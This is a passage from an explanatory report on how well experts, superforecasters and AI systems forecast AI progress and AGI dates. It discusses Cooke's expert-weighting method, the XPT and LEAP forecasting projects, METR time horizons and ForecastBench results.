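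Asking for ranges also helps, even without an exam. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging their end points gives a range from 5 to 6, which both consider unlikely. Averaging their probabilities, as AI Impacts does with its survey curves, keeps both possibilities. For the 48 experts on salmonella, the average of the individual medians was 533, while the medians of the combined distributions were close to the true value of 200.

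Across the 49 studies, averaging the experts' medians typically produced errors 65% larger than the performance-weighted method did. Cooke and colleagues call this a 65% reduction in error, but a ratio of 1.65 means a reduction of 39%. Averaging medians also produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining full distributions with equal weights did. Dividing one ratio by the other suggests that errors with equal weights were only about 13% larger than with performance weights. Most of the gain came from asking experts how uncertain they were and combining their full distributions.

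Two things limit how far this record can support a forecast of AGI. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both large validation studies, though the data are public. More importantly, Colson and Cooke explain that analysts can seldom check forecasts of the quantities they care about, because they turn to experts only when the answer is unavailable. The evidence therefore shows only that skill on some seed questions carries over to other seed questions from the same study.

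The Good Judgment Project provides better evidence because the answers to its main questions became known. Tetlock's team chose its superforecasters from more than 3,000 people based on their early results, and those chosen also did well on later questions. Colson and Cooke see this as strong support for weighting people by performance. But the later questions were much like the earlier ones, and most concerned events one to six months away.

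### Forecasts more than five years ahead

Records of long-range forecasts are hard to score. For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy looked for a study that had scored a large set of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, with clear wording, stated probabilities and a baseline for comparison, but found none. Even the most prominent old studies seem never to have included a check of their own forecasts.

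A 1964 forecast was that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". The Open Philanthropy researcher asks whether "high-IQ" would cover a machine that did well only on IQ tests, or one that beat people at chess. Deep Blue had beaten people at chess by 2000, so the forecast is right if "high-IQ" means better than humans at a single intellectual task, but wrong if it means generally capable.

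Steady trends can be predictable over decades. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and it turned out to be about 6.1 billion. Political events are harder to predict. In an earlier project Tetlock asked experts about events up to 25 years ahead, but when he published the results in 2005, few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. His "long-term" results therefore mostly cover three to five years. Accuracy fell towards chance over that period, though by less than people's summaries suggest, according to Open Philanthropy.

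Tetlock and colleagues later returned to the longer forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997, about things that change slowly. Over periods of up to 25 years, specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but they had no such advantage in predicting changes to national borders. So expertise can improve forecasts decades ahead on some subjects, but nobody knows whether AGI is one of them. Forecasters can also start from the fact that borders and nuclear arsenals usually stay as they are, whereas AGI has no earlier cases to count.

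### Attempts with AI experts

Firschein, Fischler and colleagues presented an early Delphi study of AI, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, at an international AI conference in 1973. The paper also includes a table that, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, appears to show the results of a poll Donald Michie took in 1972. Almost all of Michie's respondents expected human-level systems to be more than 20 years away. They were right, but they could have reached that answer from many different views of AI, so it is weak evidence of which respondents understood AI best.

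Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, came closer to Cooke's approach. In 2018 they surveyed people at three AI conferences and received 164 complete responses. They defined human tasks as everything people are paid to do, and asked separately about narrow systems that could do a given share of tasks between them and about a single broadly capable system. These are the median waits, in years from 2018, for a 50% chance that AI could do the tasks at least as well as a typical person:

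| Share of human tasks | Narrow systems together | One broad system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | Not asked |
| 90% | 25 | 32.5 |
| 99% | 50 | 50 |

Respondents expected a single system that could do 90% of tasks to take about seven years longer than a collection of specialised systems. For 99% of tasks, the medians are equal, but the combined curves are about six years apart. They evidently thought that getting from 90% of tasks to 99% would take much longer than getting from many narrow systems to one general one.

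The survey also included four questions to test the experts, with answers due within three years. They concerned self-driving cars, DeepMind's achievements and, depending on the conference, either the video game Dota 2 or the use of deepfakes in American elections. Some answers were still unknown when the team wrote its paper, so it used a substitute called "naïve calibration". The team flagged the 41 of 157 experts who had given a chance of 0% or 100%.

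The flag had no significant relation to the experts' median dates, but it was related to the width of their ranges for the 99% systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues called the results inconclusive. The check is also unfair in some cases, because on one question it flagged anyone who saw no chance of cars that could drive themselves anywhere by the end of 2021, and no such cars arrived. Even with all the answers in, four questions would have been far too few to set weights.

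The choice of panel mattered more, as people at the conference on human-level AI gave much earlier dates than those at the two general conferences. After adjusting for job, region and gender, their median forecast of the time until a broad system could do 99% of tasks was less than half that of the other group. They may have thought harder about the question, or chosen the field because they were already optimistic. Only testing the two groups' forecasts could help decide between these explanations, and even that might not be conclusive.

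A more recent exercise used ranges, as Cooke's method does. Late in 2024 the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, many of them as 90% confidence intervals. For one question, readers estimated what percentage of the other contestants the best AI system would have beaten in a well-known programming contest. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) noticed that these intervals were so narrow and so scattered that at most half of them could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be, even though an interval of 0 to 100 was certain to contain it.

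No possible answer would have made more than half of the respondents right, so the group was overconfident before any question had resolved. At best, half of their intervals would miss the truth, as the expert's did in the worked example. Carlini found similar overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought language models would never be useful. His readers chose to take part and weren't necessarily experts, but the record of Cooke's 530 specialists gives little reason to expect much better from AI researchers.

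### The seed-question problem

None of these attempts weighted AI experts by their performance on a proper test. One reason is probably the effort required, since Hanea and Nane call Cooke's method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. A deeper difficulty is that someone would have to decide which answerable questions test a person's ability to forecast when AI will reach general capability.

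Benchmark questions are the obvious choice for testing forecasters because there are plenty of them. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that, in a set of AI forecasts Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, 69 of 111 questions had resolved by June 2023. But forecasters such as Lifland and Erdil can largely agree about benchmarks and still put AGI decades apart, so benchmark questions wouldn't test the belief they disagree on.

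The weights could still change the forecast a good deal. Suppose one expert gives AGI a 70% chance by 2040 and another gives it 10%. With equal weights, the forecast is 40%. If the first expert does much better on benchmark questions and gets 90% of the weight, the forecast rises to 64%. This increase of 24 percentage points is an improvement if skill with benchmarks carries over to AGI, but otherwise it only reflects how closely the first expert follows test scores.

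Epoch AI found that people who expect AGI early also tend to expect faster benchmark gains. An exam would therefore tend to give them more weight after a year of surprising advances and less after a slow year. The panel's date for AGI would then shift with last year's benchmark results, even if nobody on the panel had changed their mind.

The outcomes of AI questions also tend to share a cause. One unexpectedly good model can raise scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge at the same time, so a forecaster's single mistake can look like several. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) found that, in simulations with related questions, the standard test failed up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have failed 5%. In three real studies, on political violence, on terrorism and conflict, and on the economy, Calleo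 estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions held only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

A simple correction scales the test statistic down in proportion to the effective number of questions. If the ten questions in the worked example were equivalent to six independent ones, T would fall from 10.6 to 6.4 and the p-value would rise from 0.014 to about 0.095, which is no longer strong evidence of overconfidence. There is a limit to how much adding more questions of the same kind helps. By Calleo's formula, if every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, a thousand questions are equivalent to fewer than 15 independent ones.

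To find better seed questions, Cooke and colleagues suggest that the analyst first imagine an experiment that would answer the real question, then look for similar experiments that someone has done but not published. For AGI, the ideal experiment would give an AI system every kind of paid work and compare the results with those of professionals. AI companies and independent testers regularly run small parts of this experiment. Before they publish, an analyst could ask experts for 90% ranges on how often a new model completes a month-long accounting project or learns an unfamiliar job from its manuals. Such questions come much closer to general capability than an exam score does, and the answers to a varied set of them would depend less on a single cause. But they test what experts know about current systems, and an expert can understand those very well without knowing how quickly the remaining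 failures will disappear.

History could provide test questions about timing. An analyst might ask how many years passed between the first demonstration of an older technology and its matching skilled workers at a whole job. The answers are already known, and the intervals are long. But people who know the history will remember the answers, and those who don't will show how well they guess about looms or autopilots rather than AI. The most relevant test would be a record of forecasts, made five or ten years ahead, of AI taking on whole occupations. Hardly anyone has such a record yet, and if the shortest timelines are right, AGI will arrive before forecasters can build one.

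For now, seed questions are probably more useful for judging how wide an expert's range should be than for deciding whose date is best. Experts in many fields give ranges that are too narrow, so there is some reason to think this overconfidence carries over from one subject to another. Suppose an AI researcher's 90% ranges have contained the truth only half the time. If that researcher is 90% sure that AGI will arrive between 2029 and 2045, a planner would do better to put the chance closer to 50%.

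## Forecasting tournaments and standing panels on AI

Forecasters have been building a record of scored AI forecasts since 2022, though few of those forecasts looked more than three years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, has collected much of this record in two projects. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran once, in 2022, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed a standing panel roughly every month since 2025. In both projects, subject experts and superforecasters answered the same questions, so the results help show whether subject knowledge or forecasting skill is more useful.

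### The 2022 tournament

In the XPT, 169 participants forecast dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among them, but a later post by the Forecasting Research Institute reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

Participants went through four stages over four months. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams made up of either superforecasters or experts. Later, each superforecaster team merged with an expert team for another round of debate, after which everyone again submitted individual forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says that people typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. By comparison, researchers spent about 15 minutes on the AI Impacts survey.

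The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and gave prizes for written arguments that helped other people forecast better. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked until then, so for long-range questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. This gives participants a reason to think carefully, but someone can score well by knowing their colleagues' opinions, even if those opinions are wrong.

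Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in the debate. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that supports their own view when there is little risk of an embarrassing result.

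The two groups also gave different dates for general capability. One question was when a single system would pass a set of tests much like those in Metaculus's AGI questions, but without having to assemble a model car. The median superforecaster said 2060 and the median AI expert said 2046, though only nine AI experts answered. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and AI experts gave 9%, though only five AI experts answered. This will be one of the first AGI forecasts that anyone can score. If Bostrom hasn't affirmed it by then, both groups will get nearly perfect Brier scores, 0.0001 and 0.008, and the result will be very weak evidence of which group understood AI better.

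Tournament participants also gave inconsistent answers, despite dozens of hours of work. In a survey after the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 15% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year. The median AI expert gave only a 5% chance of such growth by 2100 when the question left out the label. The chance can't be lower over the longer period, because it includes the shorter one. Superforecasters' answers were inconsistent in the same way, but the gap was less than a percentage point.

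### Four results on AI

By mid-2025 the institute could score some of the short-range AI questions. Three concerned benchmarks for language models: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, the multi-subject exam; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. The fourth concerned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved the standard for in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the chances that each group had assigned to what happened:

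| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' chance divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups were too pessimistic, and the superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about all four results. How much this favours the experts depends on whether the results count as independent evidence.

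If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be the product of their separate chances, about 1 in 500 by the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. The results would then favour the experts by 65 to 1. But if one cause produced all four, they count as a single result, and the ratio is between 2 and 4 to 1. A reader who initially trusted both groups equally would become nearly certain that the experts understood AI better if the results were independent, but only mildly inclined to think so if they shared a cause.

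The four results are probably much closer to a single event than to four independent ones. All four are written tests, three of them mostly for language models, and everyone made their forecasts shortly before ChatGPT came out. A forecaster who underestimated how much larger models and better training would improve performance would have been wrong on all of them. The Olympiad adds some independent evidence, because in 2022 someone could have expected high exam scores and still doubted that AI would write long proofs.

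### A tie over 38 questions

On the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, which averaged 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The tie hides errors in opposite directions. Experts were closer on AI, but superforecasters were closer on climate technology:

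| Climate result for 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and carbon capture. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture, where their median forecast was 60 times too high. The AI experts may have done better because they understood language models, or just because specialists tend to be optimistic about their own technology and AI happened to progress quickly. Four related results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

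Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median showed no sign of beating the trend rule. The institute attributes this to the many questions about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Neither rule is much use for forecasting AGI, because the first predicts that it will never arrive and the second needs a series of numbers to extend, and there is no agreed one.

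The institute also checked whether the most accurate participants shared a view of the long-range risks, and found that they didn't. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. Readers therefore can't use the scores so far to choose between someone who thinks AI is very dangerous and someone who doesn't. Accurate short-run forecasters might still be better at long-range forecasts on average.

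### A panel with monthly questions

LEAP asks its questions repeatedly, so it can produce scores much faster than a single tournament. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an initial panel of 339 experts: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. The institute plans to continue the panel until 2028.

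Experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and write down their reasons. For most quantities they give a middle estimate and the numbers they think the outcome has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. These ranges let analysts separate the variation that comes from each expert's own uncertainty from the variation that comes from disagreement between experts. Murphy and colleagues found an almost even split, with 49% from uncertainty and 51% from disagreement.

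The disagreement doesn't follow professional lines. The four kinds of expert differed significantly in 32 of 408 pairwise comparisons of their forecasts, and chance alone would produce about 20 such differences. Economists and industry staff on this panel had much the same median forecasts, although economists are often said to be sceptical about AI and industry staff enthusiastic.

### Votes and probabilities

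Some of LEAP's questions have no public fact to settle them, so the panel will judge the answers itself. In the first survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It then asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description, at the end of 2030, as closest to what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%.

The first version of the report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Two readers objected on an online forum that the share of a vote differs from the chance of an event. For example, a candidate polling at 55% may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

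Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose it anyway. Her average expected share is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

She could defend three answers: 26% as the average share she expects, 20% as the chance of rapid progress, and 10% as the share she thinks most likely. The institute scores the question by squared error, so her best answer is 26%. That is also the probability that a panellist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid", not the probability of rapid progress.

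The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question itself, arguing that a forecast of votes can be scored by counting them, while there is no objective way to score a forecast of "rapid progress". It added that even a panellist who will call any progress rapid can forecast how colleagues will answer.

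That is a reasonable defence, but correcting the description doesn't change the answers panellists had already given. At least one superforecaster said he had misread the question, and if the report's own writers confused a share with a probability, other panellists probably did too. The published 23% therefore probably mixes answers to different questions.

The critics also disliked the slow scenario, in which AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Anyone who expected less progress still had to choose it as the closest match. That is logically fine, but the label "slow" may have led some people to treat that much progress as the minimum.

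### The panel's dates for AGI

The panel's spring 2026 forecast for AGI also depends on a vote. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

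Because these dates are conditional on agreement this century, even odds overall fall at the 62.5% point on the experts' conditional curve (0.5 / 0.8). A straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts that at about 2057 or 2058. The other dates move as well:

| Overall chance | Point on the conditional curve | Approximate year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 31.25% | 2042 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 2057–2058 |
| 75% | 93.75% | Between 2065 and 2100 |

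The later dates shift much more than the early ones because the curve flattens. The size of the shift also depends on the 80% probability of agreement this century. With the same dates but a 95% probability, the chance of agreement reaches 50% in about 2052. With a 60% probability, it reaches 50% after 2065, and with a probability below 50%, it doesn't get there before 2100. The superforecasters' 2047 needs the same adjustment, which moves it to the mid-2050s if their curve rises at about the same rate as the experts'.

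A majority of the panel also has to agree that AGI exists, which could take some time after it arrives. The public argument over Jensen Huang's announcement shows how little agreement there may be. A panellist who is certain that AGI will arrive but expects colleagues to argue about the definition for years should give a later date. The institute plans to continue only until 2028, so people forecasting a vote in 2050 had to imagine who would be voting.

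### LEAP's first scores

It is too early to score LEAP's forecasts for 2030, but AI has already reached the levels given in several of them. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of its forecasts with the results in October 2026, and the institute has commented on others.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
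| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Experts: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task done with 80% success | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work assisted by AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
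| AI solving, or greatly helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | Experts: 60% chance by 2040 | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |

Experts' forecasts were most clearly wrong on FrontierMath. Only 23% of experts gave a median forecast of 90% or higher for the 2030 score, and AI passed that level four years early. Todd's first forecast was little better. He predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025.

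He blames part of his error on extending the trend in percentage points. Near the bottom of the scale, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. One way to allow for this is to extend the trend in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The best FrontierMath score was 2% at the start of the forecasting period in late 2024 and about 41% at the end of 2025. Extending that trend for nine more months gives 70% in percentage points and 91% in log-odds, which is close to the actual 94%.

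This calculation works suspiciously well in hindsight. OpenAI's o3 model had raised the score to about 24% in December 2024, and the same calculation from that point gives only 55%. A forecaster at the end of 2025 had no firm reason to prefer one starting point over the other. Todd says his forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend since 2024 and the slower one before it, but the faster trend continued.

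The LiveCodeBench Pro result is less certain than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert substantially underestimated progress. A reader pointed out beneath the announcement that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The previous leaders had solved one each, though three between them. Each problem is therefore worth nearly seven percentage points. Todd's figure for the end of 2025 is higher, at 53%, which would be eight out of 15, so the forecast was too low by either figure.

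Forecasters may have misjudged workplace use of AI because of the starting value the institute gave them. That value, 2% of work hours in late 2024, came from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. A forecaster who saw 2% and predicted 4% expected use to double in a year. If the true figure rose from 4.1% to 5.7%, an increase of about 40%, that forecast underestimated the level of use but overestimated its growth.

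The Millennium Prize forecast is different because the experts gave a probability. An early success doesn't make their median forecast of 60% by 2040 wrong, and gives it a Brier score of 0.16. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, which scores above 0.49, and another quarter gave more than 81%, which scores below 0.04. Some experts therefore did very well on this question, which the median alone doesn't show.

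### The time horizon as a target

The 3.1 hours in the table comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people take on a set of software tasks, and then record which of them a model completes. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, they fit a logistic curve to each model's results. In its usual form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

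P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂ t))

Here a reflects the model's overall level of ability, and b shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the value of t at which P is 80%. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks and b is 0.7. Going from 50% to 80% success raises the odds from 1 to 4, which adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the log-odds. Each halving of the task's length adds 0.7, so it takes about two halvings to reach 80%, and the 80% horizon is about two hours.

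METR's time horizon is a good target for forecasters because, unlike an exam score, it has no maximum. The trend can therefore continue for as long as METR can find longer tasks. But forecasters also have to account for METR's testing, since it doesn't test every model and sometimes takes a while to test new ones.

When LEAP's spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. Superforecasters expected it to reach 3.5 hours by the end of the year, experts 3.4 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos preview. Most of the progress that forecasters had expected over about eight months appeared within three weeks. Todd had forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought this was on track.

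The panel also forecast when the horizon would reach eight hours, with median dates of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The experts' two forecasts are hard to reconcile, because they expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months but from 3.4 to 8 hours in three or four years, though each increase is 1.2 doublings.

They may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on computing power or a shortage of long test tasks. Medians from separate questions can also look inconsistent even when most individuals' answers are consistent. Still, a drop to a quarter of the recent speed or less is a strong prediction, and people can easily make it by accident if they choose a reasonable-looking year without working out the rate it implies. If the horizon does reach six hours by the end of 2026, it will be less than half a doubling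 short of eight hours.

### A survey that mostly got 2025 right

Not every group underestimated progress. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. The website AI Digest recruited them mostly through social media and its newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, much earlier than LEAP's forecasts.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
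|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-Bench Verified, where many expected scores to rise quickly to the practical maximum of around 90%. They underestimated progress most on Cybench, partly because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking. Their overall median for FrontierMath was close to the result partly because it combined forecasts made before and after o3. The median before o3 was well below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was somewhat above it.

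The respondents' ranges were also much better than those of Carlini's readers. They could add 80% intervals to their forecasts, and about a third did. Here is how many contained the result:

| Question | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Public concern about technology | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
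| AI companies' revenue | 57.7% |

Weighted by the number of intervals, about 81% of the 80% intervals contained the result on the five benchmarks, and 65% did on the other two questions. The first figure shows almost perfect calibration, but it rests on only five outcomes, and a different year could have moved all five in the same direction. The people who gave ranges may also have been more careful than those who didn't.

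The group did worst on outcomes other than test results. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but they had $30.4 billion. Part of the error again came from the survey's starting value of $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The true total for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, though even tripling that would have given only $19 billion.

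Although the group expected AI to transform the world within a few years, it underestimated how much customers would pay for it. The group also overestimated how much voters would worry about AI. It expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

### AI against human forecasters

AI may overtake people at forecasting itself. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) adds that many respondents didn't think this would prove much. Good Judgment employs superforecasters, so it has a stake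 in the answer.

In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed, meaning that the scores were statistically indistinguishable. The panel's question was about beating the human score, so parity doesn't settle it, but it makes 2030 look late and 2033 very late. In October 2025 the institute had projected from the trend in scores that parity would come in November 2026. That was closer than any of the three medians, although the medians were for the harder milestone of beating the human score.

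The comparison has weaknesses. The human score comes from one exercise in 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems are competing against people who stopped forecasting in the contest two years ago. Since the questions are now different, the institute has to adjust for their difficulty. It also tests many systems, which makes it more likely that one will pass the human score by luck. Dominus (2026) examined the questions taken from prediction markets, where entrants are shown the current market price. After allowing for the 527 entrants tested, none had beaten that price by 11 August, including the superforecasters.

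Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison in which professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the score of a team of the best bots against a team of professionals, where zero is a tie and a negative score means that the professionals won:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
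| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, so the best people may have a small lead. AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the open Metaculus Cup in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies involved, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

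The evidence for extrapolation comes mostly from long, steady series, such as the improvement of Go programs by about a stone a year for decades. The first four scores in the table are noisy and cover a single year, so they aren't a trend in the same sense. Anyone who extended them would have predicted that the professionals' lead would keep growing.

AI systems don't solve the calibration problem for AGI, even if they are now as good as the best human forecasters, because their record also consists mostly of short, clear questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. LEAP's date for AGI is a conditional forecast.

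Developers can run an AI system repeatedly on a past question, giving it only the information available at the time, which they can't do with people. In principle, they could train a model only on text written through 2005, ask it thousands of questions about 2015 and 2025, and get the long-range record that human forecasters lack. They would have to train it from scratch, because models already trained on text about the outcomes are bad at disregarding it. The record would measure how well that model forecasts ten or twenty years ahead in general, which may not carry over to AGI.

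### Whether the AGI dates are too late

Most of the misses on FrontierMath, coding and revenue were underestimates. Todd found that superforecasters and the public most underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, followed by AI experts, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. If people who underestimate progress on benchmarks also underestimate progress toward AGI, LEAP's dates are too late.

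Among the 264 panel members who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the expected impact of AI by 2040 rose by 0.39 levels for superforecasters and 0.20 for experts, on a ten-level scale. The superforecasters had been more cautious, so they were right to move further. The 2050 date comes from the same spring survey, so it reflects the surprises of 2025, but not the 94% on FrontierMath or the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem.

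There are two reasons to hesitate before moving the dates further. First, people tend to write benchmark questions about tasks that AI is just beginning to manage, and companies then train their models for those tasks. AI is likely to learn them early, but AGI also requires the tasks that take longer. Second, forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate than those about benchmarks. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by late 2026, and there hasn't been one.

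In Epoch AI's review, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast benchmark results very slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, a difference well within chance. But most results in 2025 were close to the median forecast, so the year was a poor test of which group was right. The much faster gains of 2026 would be a better test if the same people's forecasts for that year were scored in the same way.

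AI passed the experts' 2030 forecast for FrontierMath about four years early. How far this should move a forecaster's date for AGI depends on what they think is holding AGI back. If they expect AGI a fixed number of years after AI reaches that level of mathematics, they should bring the date forward by about four years. They have no reason to move it if they think the obstacle is learning on the job, as a new employee does.

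Most people are unsure which of these is right, and their median forecast can then respond unevenly to new evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a fast scenario with AGI in 2032 and 70% to a slow one with AGI in 2060. If recent results are twice as likely in the fast scenario as in the slow one, the fast scenario's chance rises to 46% and the median stays at 2060. If they are four times as likely, its chance rises to 63% and the median drops to 2032. A planner who sees only the median would miss the first update entirely and see the second as a jump of 28 years.

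## How predicted dates for general AI have moved

People have been predicting dates for general AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Many forecasters have also changed their dates, and the pattern of changes can show whether they respond sensibly to new evidence.

### Predictions that have expired

The mathematician I. J. Good made some of the most specific early forecasts, which Muehlhauser traced to the original sources. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted that machines designing better machines would drive an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any human in about 1994, give or take ten years, but none existed by the end of 2004.

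Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The prediction is vague, but on any ordinary reading it had failed by the end of the century. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him making a much more famous prediction, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years, but he may never have said it. Minsky wrote a long denial and later said the quotation was made up. The article is unreliable, since it calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and claims that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the moon for months.

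Minsky later said he had shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who estimated that general AI would take four to 400 years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing this before 1981, so Minsky may have misremembered in his own favor. The range is also so wide that it is nearly impossible to get wrong and doesn't help with planning.

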